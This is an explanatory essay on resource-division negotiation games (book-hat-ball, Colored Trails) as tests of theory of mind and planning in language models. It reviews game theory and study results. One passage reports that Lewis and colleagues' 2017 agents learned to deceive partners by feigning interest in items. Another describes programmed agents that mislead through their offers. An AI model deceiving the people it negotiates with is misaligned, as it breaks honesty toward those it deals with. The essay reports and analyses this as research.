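# Simple negotiation games as a test of theory of mind and multi-step planning in language models

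## What a resource-division game can show about a player

A resource-division game is a negotiation in which players split or trade a fixed set of goods and score points for what they end up with. For example, two players might exchange messages and offers to try to agree on how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Economists and psychologists have long used such bargaining games to study people. The games are small enough to solve by hand, but as in real negotiation, each side wants more for itself, needs the other's consent, and does not know exactly what the other wants.

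Researchers now have language models play resource-division games. These models are programs that learn from large bodies of text to write text of their own, so they can read an offer and write a reply. When a model scores well, researchers often credit it with some mix of three skills. Strategic optimisation is choosing offers and replies that raise one's own score, given how the other player will respond. Theory of mind is inferring what another agent wants, believes or intends, and using that to predict what the agent will do. Multi-step planning is choosing a move based on the later offers and replies it will lead to. Because the skills overlap and a score is a single number, it takes some care to work out which skills a given game requires and whether a player could have done as well with none of them.

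### One book, two hats, three balls

In the game format from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), players A and B might divide a pool of one book, two hats and three balls. Each player has private values, which are the points each good is worth to that player and are hidden from the other. The book is worth 1 point to A, each hat 3 and each ball 1. For B, the book is worth 4 points, each hat 0 and each ball 2. The whole pool is worth 10 points to either player.

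A player's utility is its score from an outcome under its own private values, so two hats and a ball give A a utility of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. If the players reach no deal, each receives its outside option, which is 0 here. A should therefore accept a deal worth 6, but it should reject the same deal if its outside option were 7.

The book can go to either player, the hats can fall in three ways and the balls in four, which makes 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 allocations. Most of them are wasteful. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no change to it can help one player without hurting the other, and only five of the 24 pass:

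| A takes | B takes | A's points | B's points | Sum | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hats | book, 3 balls | 6 | 10 | 16 | −4 |
| 2 hats, 1 ball | book, 2 balls | 7 | 8 | 15 | −1 |
| 2 hats, 2 balls | book, 1 ball | 8 | 6 | 14 | +2 |
| 2 hats, 3 balls | book | 9 | 4 | 13 | +5 |
| everything | nothing | 10 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

A holds both hats in all five, for the plain reason that hats are worth nothing to B.

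Suppose that neither player knows the other's table, and they settle on what looks fair, which is three objects each, with each kind of good split as evenly as possible. A takes a hat and two balls and scores 5, while B takes the book, a hat and a ball and scores 6. If A then trades one ball for B's hat, each player still has three objects, but A scores 7 and B scores 8. Both gain 2 points from this swap, and they missed it only because neither knew what the other wanted.

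Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Agency Through Negotiations*, call a game integrative when the sides value the issues differently and can trade across them. Models of that time gained little from such trades. In a two-issue game, the deals that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 made with copies of themselves averaged between 0.45 and 0.56 of the maximum, while simply splitting each issue in half would have given each side 0.50.

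### Learning what the other side wants

Preference inference is working out the other player's private values from its messages and offers. In a game this small, one can list the possible values and narrow them down. If A knows that values are whole numbers and that the pool is worth 10 to B, 14 sets of values are possible. If B says it has no use for hats and A believes it, four remain, in which the book and each ball are worth 10 and 0, 7 and 1, 4 and 2, or 1 and 3. If B would also rather have the book than one ball, but would give up the book for all three balls, only 4 and 2 fits.

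A does not always need to work out B's exact values. While all four tables are still possible, an offer of the book and two balls is worth 10, 9, 8 or 7 points to B, so A can tell that the offer is generous whichever table is right. A little inference may be enough to get most of the possible gain, so a good deal is poor evidence that a player knows the other side's values exactly.

Davidson and colleagues equate theory of mind in negotiation with this estimate of the other side's payoffs. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, also count next-action prediction, the skill of forecasting the other player's next offer or reply. A player can have one skill without the other. A might know B's table perfectly and still mispredict B's reply by misjudging how stubborn B is. Or A might notice that B has refused every opening offer so far and predict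 another refusal without knowing why.

Theory of mind also comes in orders. First-order reasoning is about what the other player wants or believes, such as "B wants the book." Second-order reasoning is about what the other player thinks one wants or believes oneself, such as "B thinks that A wants the book." If A reasons this way, it can ask for the book early and later pretend to give it up reluctantly, hoping to get a ball or two in return, though it really loses only 1 point. A should also consider whether B's remark about the hats was honest.

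Language models can predict another player's moves correctly and still fail to act on those predictions. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict others literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them functional theory of mind. They had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model released by Meta in 2023, predicted the opponent's move correctly 94.3% of the time. Yet it fell 0.904 points a round short of the best possible score, compared with 1.0 for random play. If it had played the winning answer to its own predictions, the shortfall would have been 0.085. The 70-billion-parameter version was hardly better, at 0.857. Those models are old, but researchers studying negotiation still have to measure separately whether a model can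 tell what the other side wants and whether it makes good offers.

### Reasoning back from the last round

So far, A has not had to think about time. Suppose A makes the first offer. If B refuses, all points shrink by 20% and B makes a counteroffer. The game ends when A accepts or refuses it. Players still get 0 if they reach no deal, an indifferent player accepts, and each player knows the other's values. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, starting with the last decision and working back to the first.

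1. In the last round A will accept anything, since refusing gives 0. B can therefore take the book and all three balls, worth 10 to B. It loses nothing by leaving A the hats, so the deal is (6,10), and after shrinkage the players score 4.8 and 8.
2. In the first round, then, B will accept any offer worth at least 8 and refuse anything less.
3. Among the allocations worth at least 8 to B, the best one for A is (7,8). A should offer the book and two balls.

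If A asks for (9,4) instead, B refuses, takes its 10 shrunken points in the next round, and leaves A with 4.8.

A needs to look ahead to see that B can get 8 points rather than 0 by refusing the opening offer, and it needs B's values to see which goods are worth 8 to B. If A lacks one of these, it makes a recognisable mistake. If A knows B's values but considers only B's immediate reply, it will reason that B prefers 4 points to nothing and ask for (9,4), or even for all the goods. If A looks ahead but assumes B's values are like its own, it will know that B can hold out for 8 points but will offer the wrong goods. For example, it might keep the book and a ball and give B both hats and two balls, which B would also refuse because they are worth 8 points by A's values but only 4 by B's.

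The right opening depends heavily on who makes the last proposal. With only one round, A can ask for everything. With two rounds, the right opening is (7,8). With a third, in which A proposes again after another 20% loss, it becomes (8,6). A could take all 10 points in the third round, when they would be worth 6.4, so B would have to leave A 8 points in the second round, and B's own 6 would have shrunk to 4.8. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (2026) describes a bargaining program built for a competition in language-based economic games, where the same pattern occurs. The player who proposes in a known final round can claim the whole pot, so the calculated opening jumps back and forth as the number of rounds goes from odd to even. To handle this, the program blends the exact answer with the answer for a game that has no last round,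 and gives the exact one its full weight only near the deadline.

The game with no last round also has a solution, which Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. It depends on each player's discount factor, the fraction of its value that a deal keeps when it is delayed by one round. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the proposer's share of the pot as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the responder's. A more patient responder has a higher δ₂, which leaves the proposer with less. If both factors are 0.8, the proposer keeps about 56%.

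If A and B were dividing 10 dollars under the two-round rules above, B could wait for 8 and A would keep only 2. With the books, hats and balls, A keeps 7. A gains the other 5 points only because the two sides want different things, and to use that difference A must either infer what B wants, which takes theory of mind, or be told. Planning alone therefore earns A far fewer points in this game than planning with knowledge of what B wants.

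Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an early Google model, haggle over the price of one item. When each knew the other's limit, the seller, who made the first offer, got the better deal. The seller also took a roughly constant share of the gap between its cost and the buyer's value, consistent with Rubinstein's formula. This is weaker evidence of planning than it may seem, because a seller who always held out for the same share, without considering what it would lose by delaying, would produce the same result. Prices also moved when the researchers made agents impatient, but they had instructed the impatient seller in its prompt to settle for a slightly lower price. A stronger test would keep the wording fixed, change the number of rounds or the rate of shrinkage, and check whether the opening offer changes accordingly.

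### What the score rewards

A game with the same goods and values can be three different tests, depending on how it rewards the players. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) defines a player's reward as X + λY, where X is the player's own points, Y is the other player's points, and λ can be anything from −1 to 1.

At λ = 0, each player keeps its own points, so A tries to get as many as B will allow. Everything above applies unchanged.

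At λ = 1 both players receive the joint total. The best deal is now (6,10), worth 16, in which each good goes to whichever player values it more. A has no reason to hide its values or to doubt the ones B reports. The players still need to communicate clearly and add correctly, but neither has to outthink an opponent, so a high score under this rule is not evidence that a player can negotiate well against one.

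At λ = −1 the scoring is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's equal loss. In the example, none of the 24 allocations produces a tie between A and B, so one player would always do better by walking away, which gives both a score of zero. Two players who understand the rule will therefore never agree. Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, under all three rules by self-play, in which a model plays against copies of itself. Scores rose steeply under the other two rules. Under zero-sum scoring, the model learned to reach agreements with its copies but did not improve against GPT-4.

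Some studies record only who came out ahead, as in the Simple Negotiation game. Scoring by wins changes what counts as a good deal, even when both players can still profit. Player A would prefer (5,4), a win, to (7,8), a loss that gives A 2 more points. The choice of scoring method can also change how models rank. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024), models traded two kinds of resource. GPT-4 won 76% of its decisive games against Claude 2.1 when it moved second, and Claude 2.1 won 72% when it moved second. But Claude 2.1 gained more on average when moving second, 2.45 compared with 1.38 for GPT-4. The researchers attributed this to GPT-4's willingness to give up a lot of the resource it had plenty of for a little of the one it lacked. In their bargaining game over 100 dollars, GPT-4 with instructions to be sly and insulting won 82% of the games that had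 a winner. It still averaged only about 49 dollars, much like ordinary GPT-4, because more of its games ended without a deal.

### Other ways to a good score

A model could play A many times and do well for at least four reasons that involve neither theory of mind nor planning. Testing each one requires a separate comparison.

The model may be following a fixed fairness rule. In the two-round example, (7,8) is the most nearly equal of the Pareto-optimal deals, so a player that always looks for an even, efficient split makes the same opening offer as one that reasoned back from the last round. Changing how fast the points shrink can distinguish the two. If they shrink by 60% instead of 20%, B can get only 4 by waiting, so a player that plans ahead proposes (9,4), while one that follows the fairness rule still proposes (7,8).

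Another remedy is to use an opponent that does not care about fairness, as Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) did with human players in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*. In their three-round bargaining game, backward induction called for an opening offer of 1.25 dollars, while an equal split would have been 2.50. People offered other people 2.11 on average. They offered 1.84 to robots that they knew played the backward-induction solution, so kindness or fear of offence explains only a small part of the gap. After instruction in backward induction, people offered the robots 1.22. Records of which amounts people looked up on a screen, and in what order, also showed that most did not look far ahead. Johnson and colleagues conclude that limited computation accounts for most of the departure from backward induction and fairness for some of it. Few studies of language models separate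 these two causes as clearly.

A good score may also depend more on the opponent than on the player. A B that accepts any offer above zero will give 9 points to an A that never thought about B. Conversely, an A that assumes B is far-sighted will offer (7,8) to a B that would have taken 4. Srivastava and Aglan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered a program with fixed rules and no language model in the competition mentioned above, where it played 117,280 games. A copy running the same policy put their account 26th of 71. They then replayed recorded bargaining games with altered versions of the program. The version that relied on the calculated equilibrium alone did far worse than the full program, which also took account of what other entrants usually accept, and no better than a version that always split the pot in half. The size of these gaps is uncertain because the recorded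 opponents cannot react to new moves, but the reason for them is clear enough: many entrants like an even split. In one set of games, they accepted exactly half the pot 83% of the time, but 48% of it only 61% of the time.

To check that a good result isn't just due to a soft opponent, researchers can test every model against the same set of opponents, preferably including some that follow rules the researchers wrote, and let each model play both sides. Davidson and colleagues had every model take both roles and both starting positions and averaged the results, since making the first offer and the wording of a role can each favour one side. They also warn against relying on games between copies of a model. A model may look good because its copy is accommodating, or look bad because it deals poorly with itself, even though it would have beaten a weaker rival. In a pure contest over one issue,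 two copies average exactly half however well or badly they play.

A good score can also come from luck. If someone picked one of the 24 allocations at random, A would average 5 points, and one pick in five would be Pareto-optimal. The standard deviation of A's score is about 2.7 points, so a mean over 25 random games has a margin of error of roughly one point either way, which is as large as the difference in A's score between (7,8) and (8,6). Ruling out luck takes hundreds of games over many different pools and values, and a random or simple rule-based player on the same games for comparison.

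The last explanation, and probably the most common, is that the model got better at following the format. A negotiation program has to state its offers in a fixed notation, count goods correctly and remember its own values. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains models on the book, hat and ball game, puts a reminder of the player's own values before every turn, because untrained models otherwise drift from them in long dialogues. Bianchi and colleagues found that in 20% of its selling games, GPT-3.5 mistook its production cost for the price it was supposed to get.

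A model that makes fewer blunders can look like a more cunning negotiator. Before training, the GPT-3.5 model used by Liao and colleagues reached a valid agreement with a copy of itself in 6.8% of games. After training, it did so in 96.4% of the games in which each player was scored on its own points. In games against people, the correlation between rounds of training and score was 0.29, but it fell to −0.04 when the researchers left out games that ended without a deal. The model had learned to close more deals without getting better terms. Comparing scores on completed deals is therefore useful, but only alongside the agreement rate, since a player that refuses all but very favorable offers will have a high average over the few deals it makes. A cleaner control would be a second model trained on the same notation without any reward for a higher score.

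Even when these explanations are ruled out, the score alone doesn't show which skill produced it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) built a repeated game of hide-and-seek with artificial opponents whose beliefs and intentions they could read directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on recorded games labelled with the right moves. Over 50 rounds against an opponent with second-order theory of mind, the trained model scored +2.3 when it was the seeker, 15.8 points more than before training. As the hider it gained 13.2 points but still ended slightly below zero, at −1.2. A second version that also had to write out its expectations improved in both roles too. But its forecasts on recorded games had an error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always guessing fifty-fifty. This check used only six games and a different interface from live play,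 so it is only a warning against inferring, as negotiation studies tend to, that a better score reflects a better picture of the opponent.

Their other approach, which is to give the player the missing information and see what changes, carries over directly to the division of goods. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, a far larger model, the opponent's true beliefs, the share of its 54 decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%. In the book, hat and ball game, this means showing A the table of B's values. If A's score jumps, A could use the information but had failed to infer it. If it doesn't change, the problem is in planning or in acting on what A knows.

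### Why small models

Here, a small model is a language model with up to about 10 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. Small models are of interest partly because they are cheaper to run. Ruling out luck takes many games, and training takes thousands more (Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds of 500 games each). Because of GPT-4's price, Davidson and colleagues ran it only about 15 times per setting, compared with at least 25 for the other models. Small models also fit on ordinary devices. At four bits per parameter, a 4-billion-parameter model takes up about 2 gigabytes, which a recent phone can hold. This is especially useful for a program that bargains on someone's behalf, because its instructions include the lowest offer its owner would accept, and that number can stay on the phone.

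The more theoretical reason is to find out whether these skills depend on scale. Hua and colleagues chose a 4-billion-parameter model to test whether targeted training could produce a capable negotiator without the capacity of the largest systems. If it can, the next question is whether the training also changes performance on tasks it did not cover, which is called transfer. A skill that disappears when the goods or the rules change was probably a habit suited to the original game.

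A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier work in which smaller models had particular trouble with stable recursive reasoning, such as "B thinks that A thinks". Its own experiments used the p-beauty contest, a game in which players try to name a number close to a set fraction of the average guess. The beliefs, goals and intended moves that smaller models wrote down were inconsistent with one another, and this made them play worse. Larger models do not always do better, though. In the hide-and-seek game, against the second-order opponent and before any special training, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1.

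## The Colored Trails game, played by agents with a known depth of theory of mind

If a score cannot show whether a player used theory of mind, researchers can instead write programs with a fixed depth of theory of mind and measure how much it raises their scores. Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij have done this in several studies with Colored Trails, a board game that researchers use to test how people and programs negotiate. Their programs, which they call agents, contain no language model. A zero-order agent learns which offers the other player tends to accept, but does not represent what that player wants. A first-order agent also reasons about the other player's goal, and a second-order agent also reasons about what the other player thinks the agent's goal is.

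### The rules

*Negotiating with other minds* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2015) describes a version in which two players start on the centre tile of a five-by-five board. Each tile has one of five colours, chosen at random. Each player gets four random chips in the same five colours and a goal tile, which is one of the 12 tiles at least three steps from the centre. Neither player knows the other's goal. To step onto a neighbouring tile, a player hands in a chip of that tile's colour.

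A player scores 100 points for each step towards its goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. A white chip may therefore be worth hundreds of points to one player and only 50 to the other. Because the goals are hidden, neither player knows what a chip is worth to the other, much as with the hidden point tables in the book, hat and ball game.

The players trade chips before they move. One proposes a new division of the eight chips, and the other accepts, makes a counteroffer, or ends the talks, in which case both keep the chips they started with. There is no deadline, but every offer lowers both players' scores by 1 point. The players exchange no messages, so they can show what they want only through their offers.

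*Higher-order theory of mind in negotiations under incomplete information*, an earlier study by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, used slightly different scoring. It subtracted 100 points for each tile a player fell short, instead of adding 100 for each step. This lowers all of a player's scores in a game by the same amount, either 300 or 400 points, so the gain from any trade is unchanged.

### One exchange at three depths

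Both studies work through the same example. A needs either a grey, a black and a white chip to reach its goal, or a grey and two whites. B opens by offering its grey chip for A's black one. Here are that offer and two possible replies:

| Deal | A's chips | B's chips | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 3 grey, 1 black | 3 white, 1 grey | 300 |
| B's offer | 4 grey | 3 white, 1 black | below 300 |
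| Reply X: 2 grey for 1 white | 1 grey, 1 black, 1 white | 3 grey, 2 white | 800 |
| Reply Y: 2 grey and the black for 2 white | 1 grey, 2 white | 3 grey, 1 black, 1 white | 800 |

A zero-order agent estimates the chance that B will accept each possible offer. It starts from past games, grouping offers by how many chips each side gives up. If B accepted 220 of 250 earlier offers of two chips for one, the estimate for any new two-for-one offer is 88%. When B makes an offer, the agent multiplies each estimate by 1 − λ once for every colour in which the offer being estimated would leave B with fewer chips than B just asked for, where λ is the agent's learning speed, between 0 and 1. After B refuses an offer, the agent similarly lowers its estimates for offers that ask for at least as much.

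Suppose X and Y both start with an estimated 50% chance of acceptance, and λ is 0.2. B asked to end up with three white chips and one black. X would leave B short of both colours, so its estimated chance falls to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32%. Y would leave B short only of white, so its chance falls to 40%. Ignoring the penalty for another round, the expected score is 0.32 × 800 + 0.68 × 300 = 460 for X and 500 for Y. The agent therefore prefers Y, and would give B the black chip without considering why B wants it.

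If A is a first-order agent, it infers B's likely goal from the offer. For each of the 12 tiles, it calculates how B's score would change if A accepted. It rules out every tile for which B would gain nothing and gives less weight to tiles for which B could have made a better offer. For one such tile, B's offer would gain it 50 points, but asking for a white chip for the black one would have gained it 150. Three likely tiles remain. Y gives B the chips to reach two of them, and X gives B the chips to reach the third. If A considers the three equally likely, Y has a two-thirds chance of letting both players reach their goals.

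The agent also looks further ahead, predicting whether B, treated as a zero-order agent, would accept, leave or make a counteroffer, and whether that counteroffer would be worth taking. It can therefore make an offer that it expects B to refuse, to draw out a better offer from B. Because the prediction may be wrong, the agent values an offer at (1 − c) × its zero-order value + c × its first-order value, where c is its confidence in first-order reasoning. That confidence usually drops early in a negotiation, when the agent knows little about B's goal, and recovers as offers come in.

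A second-order agent also considers that B may be reading A's offers in the same way. A can ask for two greys and two whites to show that it has no use for the black chip, which helps B find a deal that suits both. Or A can keep the black chip in its offer and pretend to need it, so that B will give more for it. The agent chooses whichever it expects to score better.

### Which agents gained

In the earlier study each pair of agents played 1,000 games. In the 2015 study they played 10 runs of 1,000 games, after 200 practice games that did not count. De Weerd and colleagues plot most of the scores against the learning speeds of both players, and in the later study a difference of 24 points or more is statistically significant at the 1% level. The pattern was as follows:

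| Pairing | Who gained more | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-order and zero-order | The slower learner | Over 400 points, in 4.4 turns, when both speeds are near 0.2; talks can collapse when both are 0 |
| First-order and zero-order | The zero-order agent, if it never adjusts | No higher than for two zero-order agents |
| First-order and first-order | Usually the slower learner | Highest when both learn as fast as possible |
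| Second-order and zero-order | As with first-order and zero-order | Same |
| Second-order and first-order | Usually the second-order agent, whoever opens | Depends mostly on the first-order agent's speed |
| Second-order and second-order | About equal | Highest when both speeds are low but above 0 |

The first-order agent did poorly against a stubborn partner because it understood what the partner wanted. The partner, a zero-order agent with a learning speed of 0, repeats the same demand forever. The first-order agent responds by finding a deal that leaves both better off than no deal but gives the partner most of the gain.

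Another cause is the agents' built-in assumption that their partners learn at the same speed as they do. A fast-learning first-order agent expects its partner to give up quickly, so it offers too much, while a slow one expects its partner never to budge. With a learning speed of 0.4 or less, a first-order agent that had to make the first offer to a zero-order agent left the negotiation instead, and both gained nothing. An agent that estimated its partner's stubbornness from experience might avoid some of these errors, so the results probably understate what first-order reasoning can do.

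Second-order reasoning helped more because the agent could use its offers to tell its partner what it needed, or to mislead it. This only works on a partner that draws conclusions from offers, so the second-order agent had no extra advantage with a zero-order partner. Two second-order agents never matched the combined gain of the best zero-order pair, partly because they used rounds on offers they expected to be refused. But they were more stable as a pair, because the learning speed that was best for each agent was also best for both together, while zero-order agents could gain individually by becoming more stubborn until the talks failed.

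De Weerd and colleagues also had 27 students play 24 games each against the agents. The students scored 60 points more than zero-order agents, 50 points less than first-order ones, and about the same as second-order ones. First-order agents therefore outscored people, although they had scored less than stubborn programs. The students' offers looked more like second-order reasoning when the students faced a second-order agent, though nobody had told them that their opponents differed. The researchers had picked games in which their simulations predicted different outcomes for different orders, so the games were not typical.

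### When practice can replace theory of mind

With enough practice, a zero-order agent may end up making the same offers as a first-order agent. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, tested how much this depends on playing the same game repeatedly. In their three-player game, everyone can see all the goals. Two rivals each make one offer to the responder, who accepts whichever is better for her, or neither. All point values are a tenth of those in the two-player game.

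One of their examples shows what each order of theory of mind adds. A zero-order agent has two offers that would each gain it 70 points, and past play gives both a 12.3% chance of success. One would cost the responder 10 points and the other would gain her 55, but they look equally good to the agent, so it picks at random. A first-order rival foresees this. If it also offers her a gain of 55, it will win three times in four, for an expected 0.75 × 75 = 56.25 points. If it offers her 60, it is sure to win and gains 70. A second-order agent competing with this rival foresees the offer of 60. Matching it gives an even chance of 65 points, or 32.5 on average, while beating it would leave a gain of only 5, so the agent matches it.

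In each of 5,000 runs, the agents played 1,000 practice games and then one scored game. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same throughout, a zero-order agent gained 14.8 points against a zero-order rival, and a first-order agent gained 16.8. When all three changed from game to game, the zero-order agent gained 0 and the first-order agent 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning brought further gains against rivals that used theory of mind themselves, but fourth-order reasoning did not.

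The 0 partly reflects a weak baseline. This zero-order agent kept separate records for each combination of board, chips and responder's goal, so it had no records for a new board and asked for all the chips. The boards also changed every time in the two-player game, but the zero-order agent in that game grouped offers by the number of chips exchanged, could learn from several offers within one game, and did well. Changing the board therefore prevents a player from relying on memorised answers, but the player may still manage with a rough rule such as "two chips for one usually works."

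### What this means for testing language models

A game measures theory of mind only if players that have it outscore players that lack it, which isn't guaranteed. In two-player Colored Trails, a stubborn zero-order agent outscores a first-order agent that gives in to it. Even when both kinds of agent are compared in the same seat, the result depends on learning speed. De Weerd and colleagues found that, against a zero-order responder, a first-order opener did better than a zero-order one when both sides learned fast, but did poorly when its own learning speed was low. A language model could therefore have theory of mind and still get a mediocre score in this game.

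When copies of the same agent compete, their scores can also fail to show their theory of mind. On the unchanging board in the three-player study, two second-order rivals gained 14.4 points each, no more than two zero-order rivals did. The second-order rivals used their better predictions to outbid each other, which raised the responder's gain from 21.4 to 28.1.

Before testing language models on a game, researchers could run programmed agents of each order through it and keep only the boards or pools on which agents of different orders score differently. The test games should also differ from those used in training. A small model that has practised thousands of times on a few pools of goods could score well without theory of mind, much as the zero-order agent came within 2 points of the first-order agent on the fixed board.

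### Level-by-level reasoning in language models

In *Game of Thoughts*, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tried to get a language model to reason through such levels. They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which is much larger than a small model. They first asked it repeatedly for a move and used how often it gave each move as its level-0 strategy. They then told it what the opponent was likely to play, asked for a reply, and built the next level from the answers.

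They compared three ways of doing this. In the first, the model replies only to the level just below, and in the second, to a random mix of all earlier levels. In both, a program plays the suggested moves against samples of the earlier strategies and favours the ones that win. In the third, a program computes an equilibrium among the moves found so far and adds the model's most common reply to it. They also compared these methods with asking the model directly and with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model first explains what it expects the opponent to do.

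One of their five games was Colonel Blotto, where two players divide units among battlefields and whoever wins more battlefields wins the game. Of the 13 allocations the unaided model favoured, 12 were easy to beat, and its top two left two battlefields empty. All three methods did at least as well as both kinds of prompting at every level. But the strategies that replied only to the previous level beat that level and often lost to an earlier one. They had an exploitability of 1, meaning that an opponent who knew the strategy could gain 1 point by playing the best reply, in a game where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Replying to all earlier levels reduced exploitability to 0.22, and the equilibrium method reduced it to 0.27.

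The gain did not appear in every game. In an all-pay auction for a 16-dollar prize, both players paid their bids but only the higher bidder won the prize. The equilibrium method had the lowest exploitability, 0.059, but it only tied with direct prompting and lost to chain-of-thought prompting. The other two methods gave unstable results.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's reasoning, since a program ran the simulations and picked the winners. Kempinski and colleagues prove that an idealised form of the third method eventually reaches an equilibrium in any finite game, provided that the model has some chance of suggesting every move, but a random move generator also meets that condition. Because the payoffs in these games are public, the model never had to infer what its opponent wanted. They suggest using the procedure to generate training data, which might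 teach a model to choose well without the outside program. They did not test this, though it would be the more interesting result for a small model.

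## The Deal or No Deal game

The book, hat and ball example comes from Deal or No Deal, a game that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017. Its players can talk to each other, unlike those in Colored Trails. Researchers have used the game to test language models ever since.

Each pool holds five to seven objects of three kinds. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each player. Every kind of object is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. The players send each other free-text messages until one of them signals that they have a deal. Each then separately states who gets what. If the two statements match, each player scores the value of the objects they get. If not, both get 0, even if they agreed in conversation and one of them recorded the deal wrongly. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both get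 0.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between paid crowd workers. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time, 76.9% of their deals were Pareto-optimal, and they scored an average of 6.0 points out of 10. They may not have tried very hard, since they earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a perfect score. When Liao and colleagues later tried similar pay, workers rushed through their games.

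All the goods together are worth 10 points to each player, so half of every kind is worth exactly 5. If a coin toss decides who gets the odd book or ball, the average is still 5. Liao and colleagues calculated that the average over all Pareto-optimal deals is 6.6, and that two copies of a model that always found the best joint deal would average 7.5 each. Two players can therefore get two-thirds of the best possible average by splitting everything evenly, without learning anything about each other. The crowd workers' 6.0 is only 1 point more than an even split gives.

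### Imitation, practice and rollouts

Lewis and colleagues first trained a small neural network to imitate the dialogues by predicting both players' words, given one player's values. The network wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. One likely reason is that there are fewer ways to word an acceptance than a counteroffer, so a program that picks likely words tends to accept.

Their first remedy was reinforcement learning, in which a program practises and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. The network played 4,086 conversations against a frozen copy of itself. After each conversation, every word the network had written received credit equal to the network's score minus its running average score, reduced by 5% for each step between that word and the end. If the network scored 8 when its average was 6, its last word got a credit of 2 and a word ten steps earlier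 got about 1.2. The researchers kept the partner frozen because the two networks drifted away from human language when both were learning. For the same reason, they trained the network to imitate the human dialogues again after every four updates.

The second remedy, dialogue rollouts, needs no further training. Before each turn, the program drafts ten possible messages. For each one, the network simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' lines. The program lowers a simulation's score if the final division is unclear, then sends the message with the highest average score.

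For example, suppose A has an offer worth 6 points and considers asking for 8 instead. If four of the five simulated conversations end with 8, 8, 8 and 7 points, and the partner walks out of the fifth, leaving A with 0, the average is 6.2, so A asks. But if the real partner would walk out two times in five, asking is worth about 4.6, and A should have taken the 6.

The researchers tested four agents against the imitation agent and against people who believed that they were talking to another person. Failed talks count as 0 in the scores:

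| Agent | Score against imitation agent | Deals reached | Score against people | Deals reached | Points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Looking ahead with rollouts added 1.9 points against the imitation agent and 0.5 against people, without further training of the network. But the planning happened in a loop that the researchers wrote around the network, so the result doesn't show that the network itself had learned to plan.

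The value of planning also depended on how well the network predicted the partner. The forecast was about as accurate as possible against the imitation agent, because the simulated partner and the real one were the same network. People were less patient than the imitation agent, and the agent with both additions tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, so many people chose 0 points over giving in. It got much better deals than the imitation agent did, but it closed so few that its overall score was slightly lower.

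Rollouts are closer to predicting the partner's next action than to inferring the partner's preferences. The network never received the partner's values and did not have to estimate them. It could do well just by predicting how people usually answer a given message.

Lewis and colleagues also report that their agents learned to deceive. In one game, only the hats were worth anything to the agent. It first asked for the hats and the books, then gave up the books and got the hats, scoring the full 10 points. A person might do this through second-order theory of mind. But an agent that had only learned that asking for more at first and then settling for less gets better deals would have written the same messages.

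### Self-play under three kinds of scoring

Liao and colleagues tested whether a far more capable language model, GPT-3.5, could improve at this game without any human examples. After each round of self-play, they trained it on the dialogues with above-average scores. They then had crowd workers play against it. When each player kept its own points, the workers this time earned 20 cents a point.

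| Scoring | Opponent | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Its copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Own points | People | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Joint total | Its copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Joint total | People | 4.6 | 11.6 at its peak | 32.7% | 64.0% |

These are large gains, but when each player kept its own points, the trained model earned only about 6 points per completed deal with a copy of itself, 1 more than an even split. GPT-4, which was not trained on the game, averaged 4.3, less than an even split would earn if the other side always accepted it.

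In the same study, another copy of GPT-3.5, trained on just 300 of the human dialogues from 2017, scored 4.8 against people, almost as much as the model with ten rounds of self-play. Two rounds of self-play after this training raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Self-play may therefore teach only a little more than the format.

Under the joint total, conversations grew longer and the models often told each other their exact values. When each model kept its own points, conversations became shorter and the vocabulary shrank, but the models did not start bluffing. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged messages that were false about the player's values, impossible, or inconsistent with what the players had agreed. It flagged 27% of messages before training and 6% after.

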